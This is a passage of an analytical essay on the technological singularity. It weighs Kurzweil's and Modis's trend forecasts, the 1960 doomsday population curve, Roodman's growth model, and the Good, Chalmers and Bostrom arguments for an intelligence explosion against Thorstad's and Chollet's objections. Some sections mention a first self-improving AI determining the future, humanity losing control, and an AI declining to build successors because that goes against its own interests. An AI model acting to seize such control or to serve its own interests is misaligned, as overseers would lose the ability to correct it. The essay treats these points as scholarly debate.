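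Kurzweil got his dates by comparing the curve with his estimate of the brain's computing speed. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. He pointed out that even a large error in the brain estimate would move these dates by only a few years. This is right if computing power keeps doubling every year, because a tenfold increase then takes little more than three years. But the dates apply only to hardware, and Kurzweil conceded that enough computing power does not produce human abilities without the right software.

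Kurzweil claimed more broadly that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000 years. Kurzweil's figure is higher because he thought the doubling was itself speeding up. Either number is hard to test. We can measure instructions per second, but there is no unit for progress in general, so nobody can say whether the smartphone was a larger advance than the washing machine.

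### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil tried to get around this by counting milestones. The first cells took billions of years to appear, he wrote, but during the Cambrian explosion major changes took only tens of millions. Our species appeared within hundreds of thousands of years, and by AD 1000 a major change in technology needed only a century or two. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted how long ago each such event happened against the time until the next, using logarithmic scales for both. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking almost to nothing near the present.

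Such a line is easy to produce by accident. If you choose one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on, the gap to the next event is always nine-tenths of the event's age, and the line is perfectly straight. Anyone who knows recent history in more detail than remote history will tend to choose events this way. A monk writing in the year 1000 who listed the world's great events might well have got the same line, with the gaps shrinking to nothing in that year.

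Kurzweil replied that he had combined fifteen lists from different sources. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't address the bias towards recent events, because all fifteen lists could share it.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, also collected milestones, but concluded that the acceleration is nearly over. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he took 28 milestones from thirteen sources, assumed that all were about equally important, and from this calculated how much complexity each had added to the world. He fitted the totals with both an exponential and an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The S-curve reached its halfway point, where change is fastest, around 1990. If that curve is right, the rate of change has already peaked.

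### Exponential curves and S-curves

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply freely at first, because there is plenty of grass, and then more and more slowly. Early on, when nearly all the room remains, the logistic looks like an exponential.

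He calculated that when an S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent above it, a gap he thought most people would notice. So a trend that has only just begun to fall visibly behind its exponential can still grow roughly sevenfold. By his account, the trends in Kurzweil's book could therefore grow by about another factor of ten, far too little for a singularity. He also found that an S-curve fitted the output of the American economy about three times better than an exponential, by a standard measure of fit, and he expected the economy's growth to slow from 2013.

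Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that the next technology starts a new one before the old one flattens, so the total keeps rising. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves makes up a larger S-curve, which must level off too. Kurzweil agrees, but he puts the final ceiling beyond the present century. They disagree about when growth will level off, and the shape of the curve so far can't show who is right. If an S-curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, then a trend that still looks exponential could have a ceiling ten times or ten billion times higher than its current level.

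Modis's own forecasts show how hard ceilings are to estimate. In 2012 he wrote that internet use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and that outside the US and the European Union it would level off at 33 percent within ten years, though he allowed for more growth there later. Ten years later, about nine in ten Americans and well over half of the people in the rest of the world were online. He also used American oil production as a standard example of an S-curve. Then drillers learned to get oil out of shale, and from 2018 on, yearly production exceeded its 1970 peak. Shale drilling was the kind of switch to a new method that Kurzweil describes.

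Modis wrote that if the milestones followed an exponential, 2025 would have to bring more of them than the whole twentieth century. It did not, which refutes Modis's exponential but not Kurzweil's. Kurzweil estimated that the whole twentieth century's progress equaled about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If that rate doubles every decade, 2025 should have brought about six years of progress at the 2000 rate, which is extraordinary but well short of 25.

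In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis also noted that none of the milestones the exponential curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. His S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in fields such as AI and robotics. Someone could argue that the rise of deep learning in the 2010s was one of the missing milestones, and there is no agreed way to decide whether it qualifies.

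### The doomsday equation of 1960

A better test needs a quantity that people actually count. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois forecast in Science that if world population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

They started from a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so a crowded population grows more slowly. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. The authors gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best-fitting curve:

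N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 percent, a very good fit for two thousand years that include the Black Death.

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the population. Here, when the population doubles, its percentage growth rate almost doubles too, so the next doubling takes about half as long. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next three doublings would take about 34, 17 and eight and a half years. Infinitely many doublings fit before the end of 2026. An exponential curve never reaches infinity on any date, so UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) and other news reports are wrong to call the growth exponential.

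At the start of 2025, 1.87 years remained, so the formula gives a population of 179 billion divided by 1.87^0.99, or about 96 billion people. The actual population was about 8.2 billion.

| Year | Doomsday curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

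For over thirty years the forecast was too low. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted by UA.News, says it did better than most professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the population fell behind the curve from around 1993. The actual and forecast populations cross at about that time, so the exact year depends on which population figures one uses.

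The hyperbola failed because population growth slowed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, only a few years after the paper came out. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that populations had grown rapidly because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents were having more of them. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, especially as they moved to cities and got access to contraception. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall, so Modis's S-curve has described population growth much better than the hyperbola.

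The curve would have failed in any case, because it requires the population to grow by 53 percent a year at the start of 2025. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so even if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 percent a year.

Von Foerster and his colleagues knew that their curve could not continue to the end. They gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a Friday the 13th (also von Foerster's birthday) was a joke. Even if doomsday moves to 2032 and the other numbers stay the same, the curve gives about 25 billion people for 2025, far more than there were. They also proposed a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, for example by taxing large families. The birth rate did roughly halve, mostly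 without compulsion outside China.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" offers one more argument for trusting the curve. By its calculations, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own prediction extended the curve only 4 percent beyond the data in time, but from three billion people to infinity.

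### Kremer, Hanson and Roodman

Economists later gave a reason why growth might depend on population size. In 1993 Michael Kremer argued that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an invention at once. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, and the larger population then produced more inventions.

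Kremer tested this with population estimates reaching back a million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer estimated a scale effect of 1.22 for the data up to 1960. The scale effect measures how strongly the growth rate depends on population size. A value of 1.22 means that doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by about 2.3, whereas growth would be exponential if the value were zero.

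Kremer also had evidence that did not rely on fitting a single curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. When Europeans reconnected them from about 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by population, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This supports the idea that larger populations invent more, but four regions are a very small sample, and they also differed in their crops and animals.

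In 2000, Hanson, whom Vinge had debated in 1998, published a different interpretation of the historical record. He found a sequence of steady exponential "modes", which he called hunting, farming and industry, rather than one smooth acceleration. The economy grew about a hundred times as fast in each mode as in the previous one, and expanded a few hundredfold before the next mode began. He suggested that another jump of that size might come within a century and would produce an economy that doubles in days.

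Steady growth over the past few decades is consistent with Hanson's view, because he expects growth to be steady until the next mode begins. But he predicts the third transition from only two earlier ones, and he himself thought the evidence was weak. The modes also don't show what would cause the next jump.

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbolic curve to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. In his model, the growth rate has three parts: one that rises with the size of the economy, a constant for depreciation, and a random shock at every moment. A plague or a change in climate can therefore delay all later history. With this model, Roodman could ask how surprising each period was, given what had come before.

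His preferred estimate of the scale effect, based on data from 10,000 BC to 2019, is 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions, so they are unsurprising. In the model's projections, an explosion to infinite output is practically certain, with an even chance that it comes by 2047.

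Roodman does not believe output can become infinite, which he says would violate the laws of physics. He suggests instead that output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy might destroy something it depends on. When he added a stock of natural resources that production depletes, output in his simulation shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

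### Weak early data and slower recent growth

All of these fits depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Estimates of ancient population come from a small number of scholars who copied and adjusted one another's figures. One source that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty at 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Income estimates are even less reliable. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman assumes $400 a year per person, so his earliest figures for world product are population guesses multiplied by a constant.

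Roodman tested how much errors in the ancient figures matter. Multiplying the oldest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, moved the median date of the explosion from 2047 to 2043. Dividing them instead moved it to 2050. The date therefore depends little on the general level of the ancient figures. But the test shifts neighbouring figures by similar amounts, so it can't show whether growth rose smoothly between them or in a few jumps. With data this rough, it is hard to choose between Roodman's curve and Hanson's modes.

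The fit also depends on where the data begin. When Roodman started at one million BC, the model implied a 98 percent chance that our ancestors' growth would never take off. He suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, or that the model leaves out something important, such as the evolution of language. The second explanation seems more likely. The model does even worse when fitted to income per person. In its typical simulated history, income explodes before 6600 BC.

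Roodman points out that since 1960 the world economy has not sped up as much as his model predicts. Without random shocks, a curve with his scale effect that explodes in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Actual growth averaged under 4 percent from 2000 to 2019 and has been around 3 percent since then, apart from the pandemic and the rebound from it. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median predicted explosion came in 2031, and adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047. With an alternative set of historical figures, also ending in 2000, the median explosion came in 2022.

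Defenders reply that they know why growth stopped accelerating. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson, discusses the models he finds most plausible, in which new ideas become harder to find, so the population must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth steady. These models can explain why growth has not accelerated since about 1880, and they also imply that it would accelerate if more output once again led to more people. That link broke when richer parents began to have fewer children, though AI workers might restore it.

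This answer is respectable, but it changes the argument. The curve was supposed to show that a singularity is likely whatever causes it. If acceleration needs a feedback that has stopped working, the forecast depends on whether something will restart it, and we can't learn that from two thousand years of population estimates. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's account of the work for a general audience, objected that models of early growth naturally stop fitting eventually, and that Kremer had sensibly adjusted his model when it stopped fitting.

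Roodman has a better argument against people who simply assume that growth will stay steady, which is that economists have no equally simple explanation for steady growth. Their standard models hardly ever produce constant growth if every ingredient of growth, including technology and population, depends on output. They produce it only when the modeller assumes that some ingredient grows at a fixed rate. American income per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, but the growth of the American population fell by three-quarters over that period, so population growth does not explain it well. Predicting steady growth is also extrapolation, though from a shorter and much better record.

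### How the dated forecasts have done

Vinge's forecasts can only be partly judged so far. His thirty-year forecast failed on an ordinary reading, since nobody in 2023 could build a machine that surpassed people in all areas. He also gave a wider window, from 2005 to 2030. He was right that no such machine would appear before 2005, but his prediction that one would appear by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2031.

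Kurzweil's hardware predictions have done fairly well, though they ran late. In 2001 he expected a supercomputer to match his figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2010. IBM's Sequoia reached it in 2012, at least in theoretical peak speed. His prediction that $1,000 would buy the same capacity by 2023 has done worse. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, can do about 660 trillion calculations per second at the kind of low precision neural networks use. At that price, $1,000 bought about a fiftieth of the target, or about a four-hundredth in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

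If computing per dollar doubles every year, a factor of fifty amounts to a delay of less than six years. But under Kurzweil's formula, it should have been doubling every eleven months by 2023, and for graphics cards it has taken much longer. Computing has kept getting cheaper, as he predicted, but without the ever-shorter doubling times that made his curve bend upwards.

His predictions about daily life are harder to score. In 2010 Kurzweil graded the predictions for 2009 that he had published ten years earlier and gave himself 86 percent. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied published predictions about AI with Kaj Sotala, asked volunteers to grade the same forecasts, and they judged fewer than half true. When he repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged only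 about a quarter true. Many of the predictions were specific enough that random guesses would probably have done far worse, but the decline gives reason to doubt his predictions for later dates.

The gap between 86 percent and less than half comes partly from the wording of the predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to refute. One example is his prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. It was literally false, because people were carrying computers in their pockets, but it could also be read loosely to mean that digital devices would get smaller, smarter and more popular, which hardly anyone doubted. His prediction for 2029 has fewer loopholes. He has said that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", so a single ordinary skill that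 no machine has would prove him wrong.

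## The argument that smarter machines would build still smarter ones

An AI that could do everything a human can do could also do AI research. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion starts from this point, and it gives people a reason to expect a singularity without extrapolating from past trends. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

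Good wanted this to happen, and he began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), written in 1965, by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper is about how the brain might store meanings and memories because, according to the abstract, designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.

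I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is very short and leaves a gap. A machine better than any person at designing machines can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the first machine, its successor can surpass it. But this establishes only one step, and an explosion also requires that every successor be a better designer than the last and that the improvements not dwindle.

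### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, restated the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues as follows:

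1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers deliberately chose cautious time frames. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

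Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any computer could do this, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle holds that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, since a system that merely acted superintelligently would change the world just as much.

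His other argument is that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it faster. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in a billion, everyone who wondered about it would live on such a planet, so our existence tells us little about how hard the task is. Chalmers agreed in his 2012 response to commentators, *The Singularity: A Reply*, that the argument from evolution should play only a secondary role.

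Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating brains isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy of a person is no cleverer than that person. Machine learning is extendible, since programmers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Developers now build the leading AI systems by machine learning, so this premise looks safer than it did in 2010. To reject it, a critic would have to hold that humans are about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level, either of which would be a remarkable coincidence.

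### Why the gains must not shrink

The step from AI+ to AI++ is much harder to defend. In the argument, AI1, the first machine more intelligent than its creator, builds AI2, which builds AI3, and so on. If each machine's intelligence exceeds its creator's by at least some fixed ratio, the machines will reach any given level of intelligence after enough generations. Chalmers gets this ratio from his proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion.

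Suppose each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations, the newest is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the series. Now suppose design ability lags behind, so a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines improve forever but never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the system that started the series. Good's claim that each machine can design a better one is true in both cases.

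The percentage gains can shrink a little without putting a ceiling on intelligence. If the nth gain is 10 percent divided by n, so that the first four are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent, intelligence still grows without limit. But it takes more than 600 generations to double and about sixty billion billion to increase a hundredfold. For growth to be explosive, the percentage gains have to stay roughly as large as they were at the start.

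The argument therefore depends most on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers called the most crucial assumption. He offered little evidence for it. He argued that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and pointed out that the relatively small gap between Turing and an average human was the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing of importance.

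The philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that large gains will continue. He also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, the example is evidence about design ability, not intelligence. And Turing's computers could not design anything, so they are no evidence that a better designer produces a better designer. These criticisms remove Chalmers's evidence for the thesis, but they don't show that it is false.

 

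Chalmers also weakens the thesis to make it easier to defend. It has to hold only for some type of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, rather than for all possible machines and without limit. This is an improvement, but the Turing example can't support even fifty generations.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that if each gain is exponentially smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each new machine must improve on its creator by a fixed minimum to count as the next one. He is right about the definitions, but a defender of the argument then has to show that there will always be a next machine, which is just as hard. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

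### What could get in the way

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by the part of the argument they affect:

- **Structural obstacles** prevent intelligence from amplifying itself. Humans may already be near the upper limit, or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains may diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles** arise if the ability that amplifies itself does not bring other important abilities with it. Machines might become ever better programmers without getting better at science or making peace.
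- **Manifestation obstacles** are the defeaters. People or machines could continue the process, but a disaster, a shortage of resources or their own choice stops them.

He considered diminishing gains the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that a modest increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. A thousand years of work by a slightly superhuman researcher, compressed into one year, would be impressive. But this reply does not support the claim that the machines would surpass us as far as we surpass mice.

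He thought the process would most likely stop because somebody did not want it to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not prevent the creation of AI+, for fear that a foreign power would create it first. An intelligent machine might also stop the process if it realised that building a more intelligent successor was against its interests. A single AI+ that valued creating successors could still continue the process if it came first, but other machines might be able to restrain it if it came later.

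### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated the same problem as a question about rates. His formula, as Thorstad gives it, is:

Rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once a system does its own design work, the effort grows with its intelligence, and the pattern of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains the same amount every year. If it stays constant, growth is exponential, perhaps at a modest rate. If it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic.

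In Bostrom's example of hyperbolic growth, a machine needs 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent as it was at the start. After 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent, and the curve reaches infinity at the end of month 18. These figures fit a case in which the developers and the machine contribute equally at first, the developers' effort stays constant, and the machine's effort grows with its intelligence.

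To defend falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under constant effort, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so the effort per unit of capacity must be falling. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, because maintaining the pace of chip improvement took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that hardware recalcitrance has been rising.

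This does not follow under Bostrom's definition. The effort needed for each *doubling* rose eighteenfold, but a doubling in 2014 added more than a million times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. Thorstad's better objection is that transistors are not units of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Without a way to convert hardware into intelligence, nobody can infer the recalcitrance of intelligence from the history of chips.

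Bostrom also described several ways progress might suddenly become easier. Developers might simplify a simulated brain so that it runs faster, feed a system the whole Library of Congress, or find one clever idea that had been missing. Thorstad finds some of these plausible but sees no reason to expect them to sustain rapid growth through many rounds. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has gained only limited benefit from it. The comparison is a little unfair, because no person has read the whole collection, as the proposed system would.

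### Thorstad's five objections and the replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might approach human intelligence. He gives five reasons for doubting that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

He first argues that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Roodman's work shows that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run, so expecting the pattern to continue is hardly extraordinary. But growth has fallen behind Roodman's curve since 1960. The historical record makes accelerating growth a less surprising prediction, but it doesn't show that machines will bring the acceleration back.

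Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish get caught first. Defenders can accept this because, as the same commenter pointed out, research can speed up even while each improvement gets harder, as long as the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. This is coherent, but only measurements of AI research can show how likely it is.

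His bottleneck objection is that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speedup would still be a dramatic change, so a bottleneck of this size would limit an explosion without preventing acceleration. The remaining tenth may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which only humans can do some research tasks, and the share of such tasks falls as AI improves. In this model, whether software progress explodes depends on the smaller of two returns, one measuring how fast effective computing power grows and the other how fast the human-only share stops holding research back. If that share shrinks too slowly, even very large gains in efficiency are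 not enough to produce an explosion.

Thorstad also expects physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, to slow growth. Few defenders of the argument would deny that this will happen eventually, so the dispute is about how far away those limits are.

His last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If that holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

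This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for games. Players of chess and Go measure strength in Elo points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves its odds exponentially. Chalmers had noted the general problem that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. Machines that score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one scale score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a logarithmic one, where the percentage gains shrink. The question depends on how much each machine improves the next one's design, and neither side can settle that by choosing a scale.

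A commenter on the *Summary* also asked why growth has to be sustained. One answer was that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The questioner replied that the break comes when humans stop being the smartest agents and lose control of their future, however long growth continues. The two were discussing different claims. Losing control might not take much more than human-level intelligence, but Chalmers's conclusion about humans and mice requires a long run of gains.

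Thorstad's 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", whereas the published version calls them "undersupported". The milder word fits his arguments better. He shows that Chalmers and Bostrom have not established that growth would keep accelerating, but this is not enough to support his remark that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

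Talking about intelligence in percentages assumes that it is a single thing. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many explain this by a general factor called *g*. Critics regard *g* as a statistical artifact. Even if it is real in humans, machines need not share the pattern, since a program can play superhuman chess and be unable to do anything else.

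Chalmers tries to do without the assumption. He considers any ability G, perhaps programming, such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode. He then considers an ability H that we care about, such as scientific reasoning. If large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H, H will explode too. He adds that G need not make a system better at H directly, so long as it makes the system better at creating systems with H. For instance, a brilliant programmer may not be happy but might be able to design happy machines.

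This answers people who think the argument is meaningless without a measure of general intelligence. It also clarifies that a defender has to name an ability that amplifies itself, since being good at tasks is not enough. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to Yudkowsky, who defined recursive self-improvement as expanding a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance.

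A system must also be able to tell which changes are improvements. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that more computing power only speeds up the search for changes. The search becomes recursive self-improvement when a reliable test of real capability guides it and the results make the system better at finding and checking further changes. A machine that used a faulty test would mostly get better at passing that test. According to the paper, evidence against its argument would be a system that kept making discoveries in changing fields, confirmed by outsiders, without any independent evaluation or equivalent mechanism of its own. Reliable testing is fairly easy in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work, but much harder for abilities such as political judgement, where a good test may take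 years.

### Chollet and the importance of surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more radical objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence exists only in relation to particular problems, a body and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well, and a child who grows up without other people does not develop ordinary human abilities. People with extremely high IQs seldom achieve extraordinary things, so he thought circumstances usually limit them more than their brains do. In his view, most of our ability lies outside our heads, in language, books and tools. Civilisation as a whole already improves itself gradually, so he saw no reason to expect a single machine to improve itself explosively.

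Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains did not evolve to build rockets, yet humans have travelled to the Moon, and no improvement in a chimpanzee's surroundings would enable it to do the same. A difference in brains can therefore matter enormously, even if differences among human brains matter less. He also thought it misleading to compare an AI with civilisation, because civilisation has never been able to redesign the brains that run it.

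Some commentators stressed the role of embodiment and culture in intelligence. Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs a body and a society, engineers can give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the whole environment. This would cost more but would not affect the logic of the argument. Today's language models already learn a great deal about human culture from text.

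Chollet's objection identifies something the proportionality thesis leaves out, though it doesn't show that an explosion is impossible. If a machine's achievements depend partly on its tools, data and experiments, then doubling its intelligence while its surroundings stay the same may make its designs much less than twice as good. The chimpanzee comparison cannot rule this out, because humans took hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate the culture that got them to the Moon.

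### One machine or the whole economy?

Even people who accept an intelligence explosion disagree about whether it would happen within a single project. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where both then wrote. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a few deep insights, build an AI that could rewrite itself, and pull ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He pointed out that evolution had produced humans from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees without steeply diminishing returns, although the brain's design had changed rather little.

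Hanson also expected a fast transition, but he thought much of the economy would speed up together. In his view, most progress comes from many small improvements by different people in different places. Innovators rarely keep a large lead, because others copy them, buy from them or hire their staff. An AI project that tried to develop everything by itself would have to outperform a world of specialists who trade with one another.

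In a later paper, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Yudkowsky concluded that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine the future of intelligent life from Earth. If Hanson is right, no single system will get far enough ahead to have that much influence, and people will have more time to react.

In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, because a simple general method had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson answered that success at one board game with fixed rules is weak evidence about broad ability. Since then, developers have had great success with general learning methods, much as Yudkowsky expected. But their systems learn from vast amounts of human writing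 and cost enormous sums, and several companies have kept pace with one another, which looks closer to what Hanson expected. These developments don't settle the debate, which was about what happens once machines do most of the design work themselves.

Chalmers's argument is compatible with either view. A single machine in a laboratory could build AI2, or millions of machines in competing firms could, as long as the gains in intelligence do not shrink.

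### How high would it go?

Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't establish where the process would stop. Chalmers needs it to reach AI++, and he assumes that the gains last long enough for it to do so. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence is multiplied by 2.6 after ten generations, 117 after fifty and almost 14,000 after a hundred. The premises give no basis for expecting one of these figures over another, and Chalmers mentions a hundred generations only as an example.

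Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a different threshold, describing an intelligence explosion as leading to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole. A machine could be much more capable than any individual and still less capable than eight billion people who divide up their work.

Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless growth, but he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so machines might far surpass us before reaching them. They might also never reach them. The gains could stay proportional for thirty generations and then shrink for reasons unrelated to physics, leaving machines about seventeen times as intelligent as the system that started the series. Whether people would experience the process as an explosion also depends on how long those thirty generations would take.

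## When a self-improving process would run to infinity

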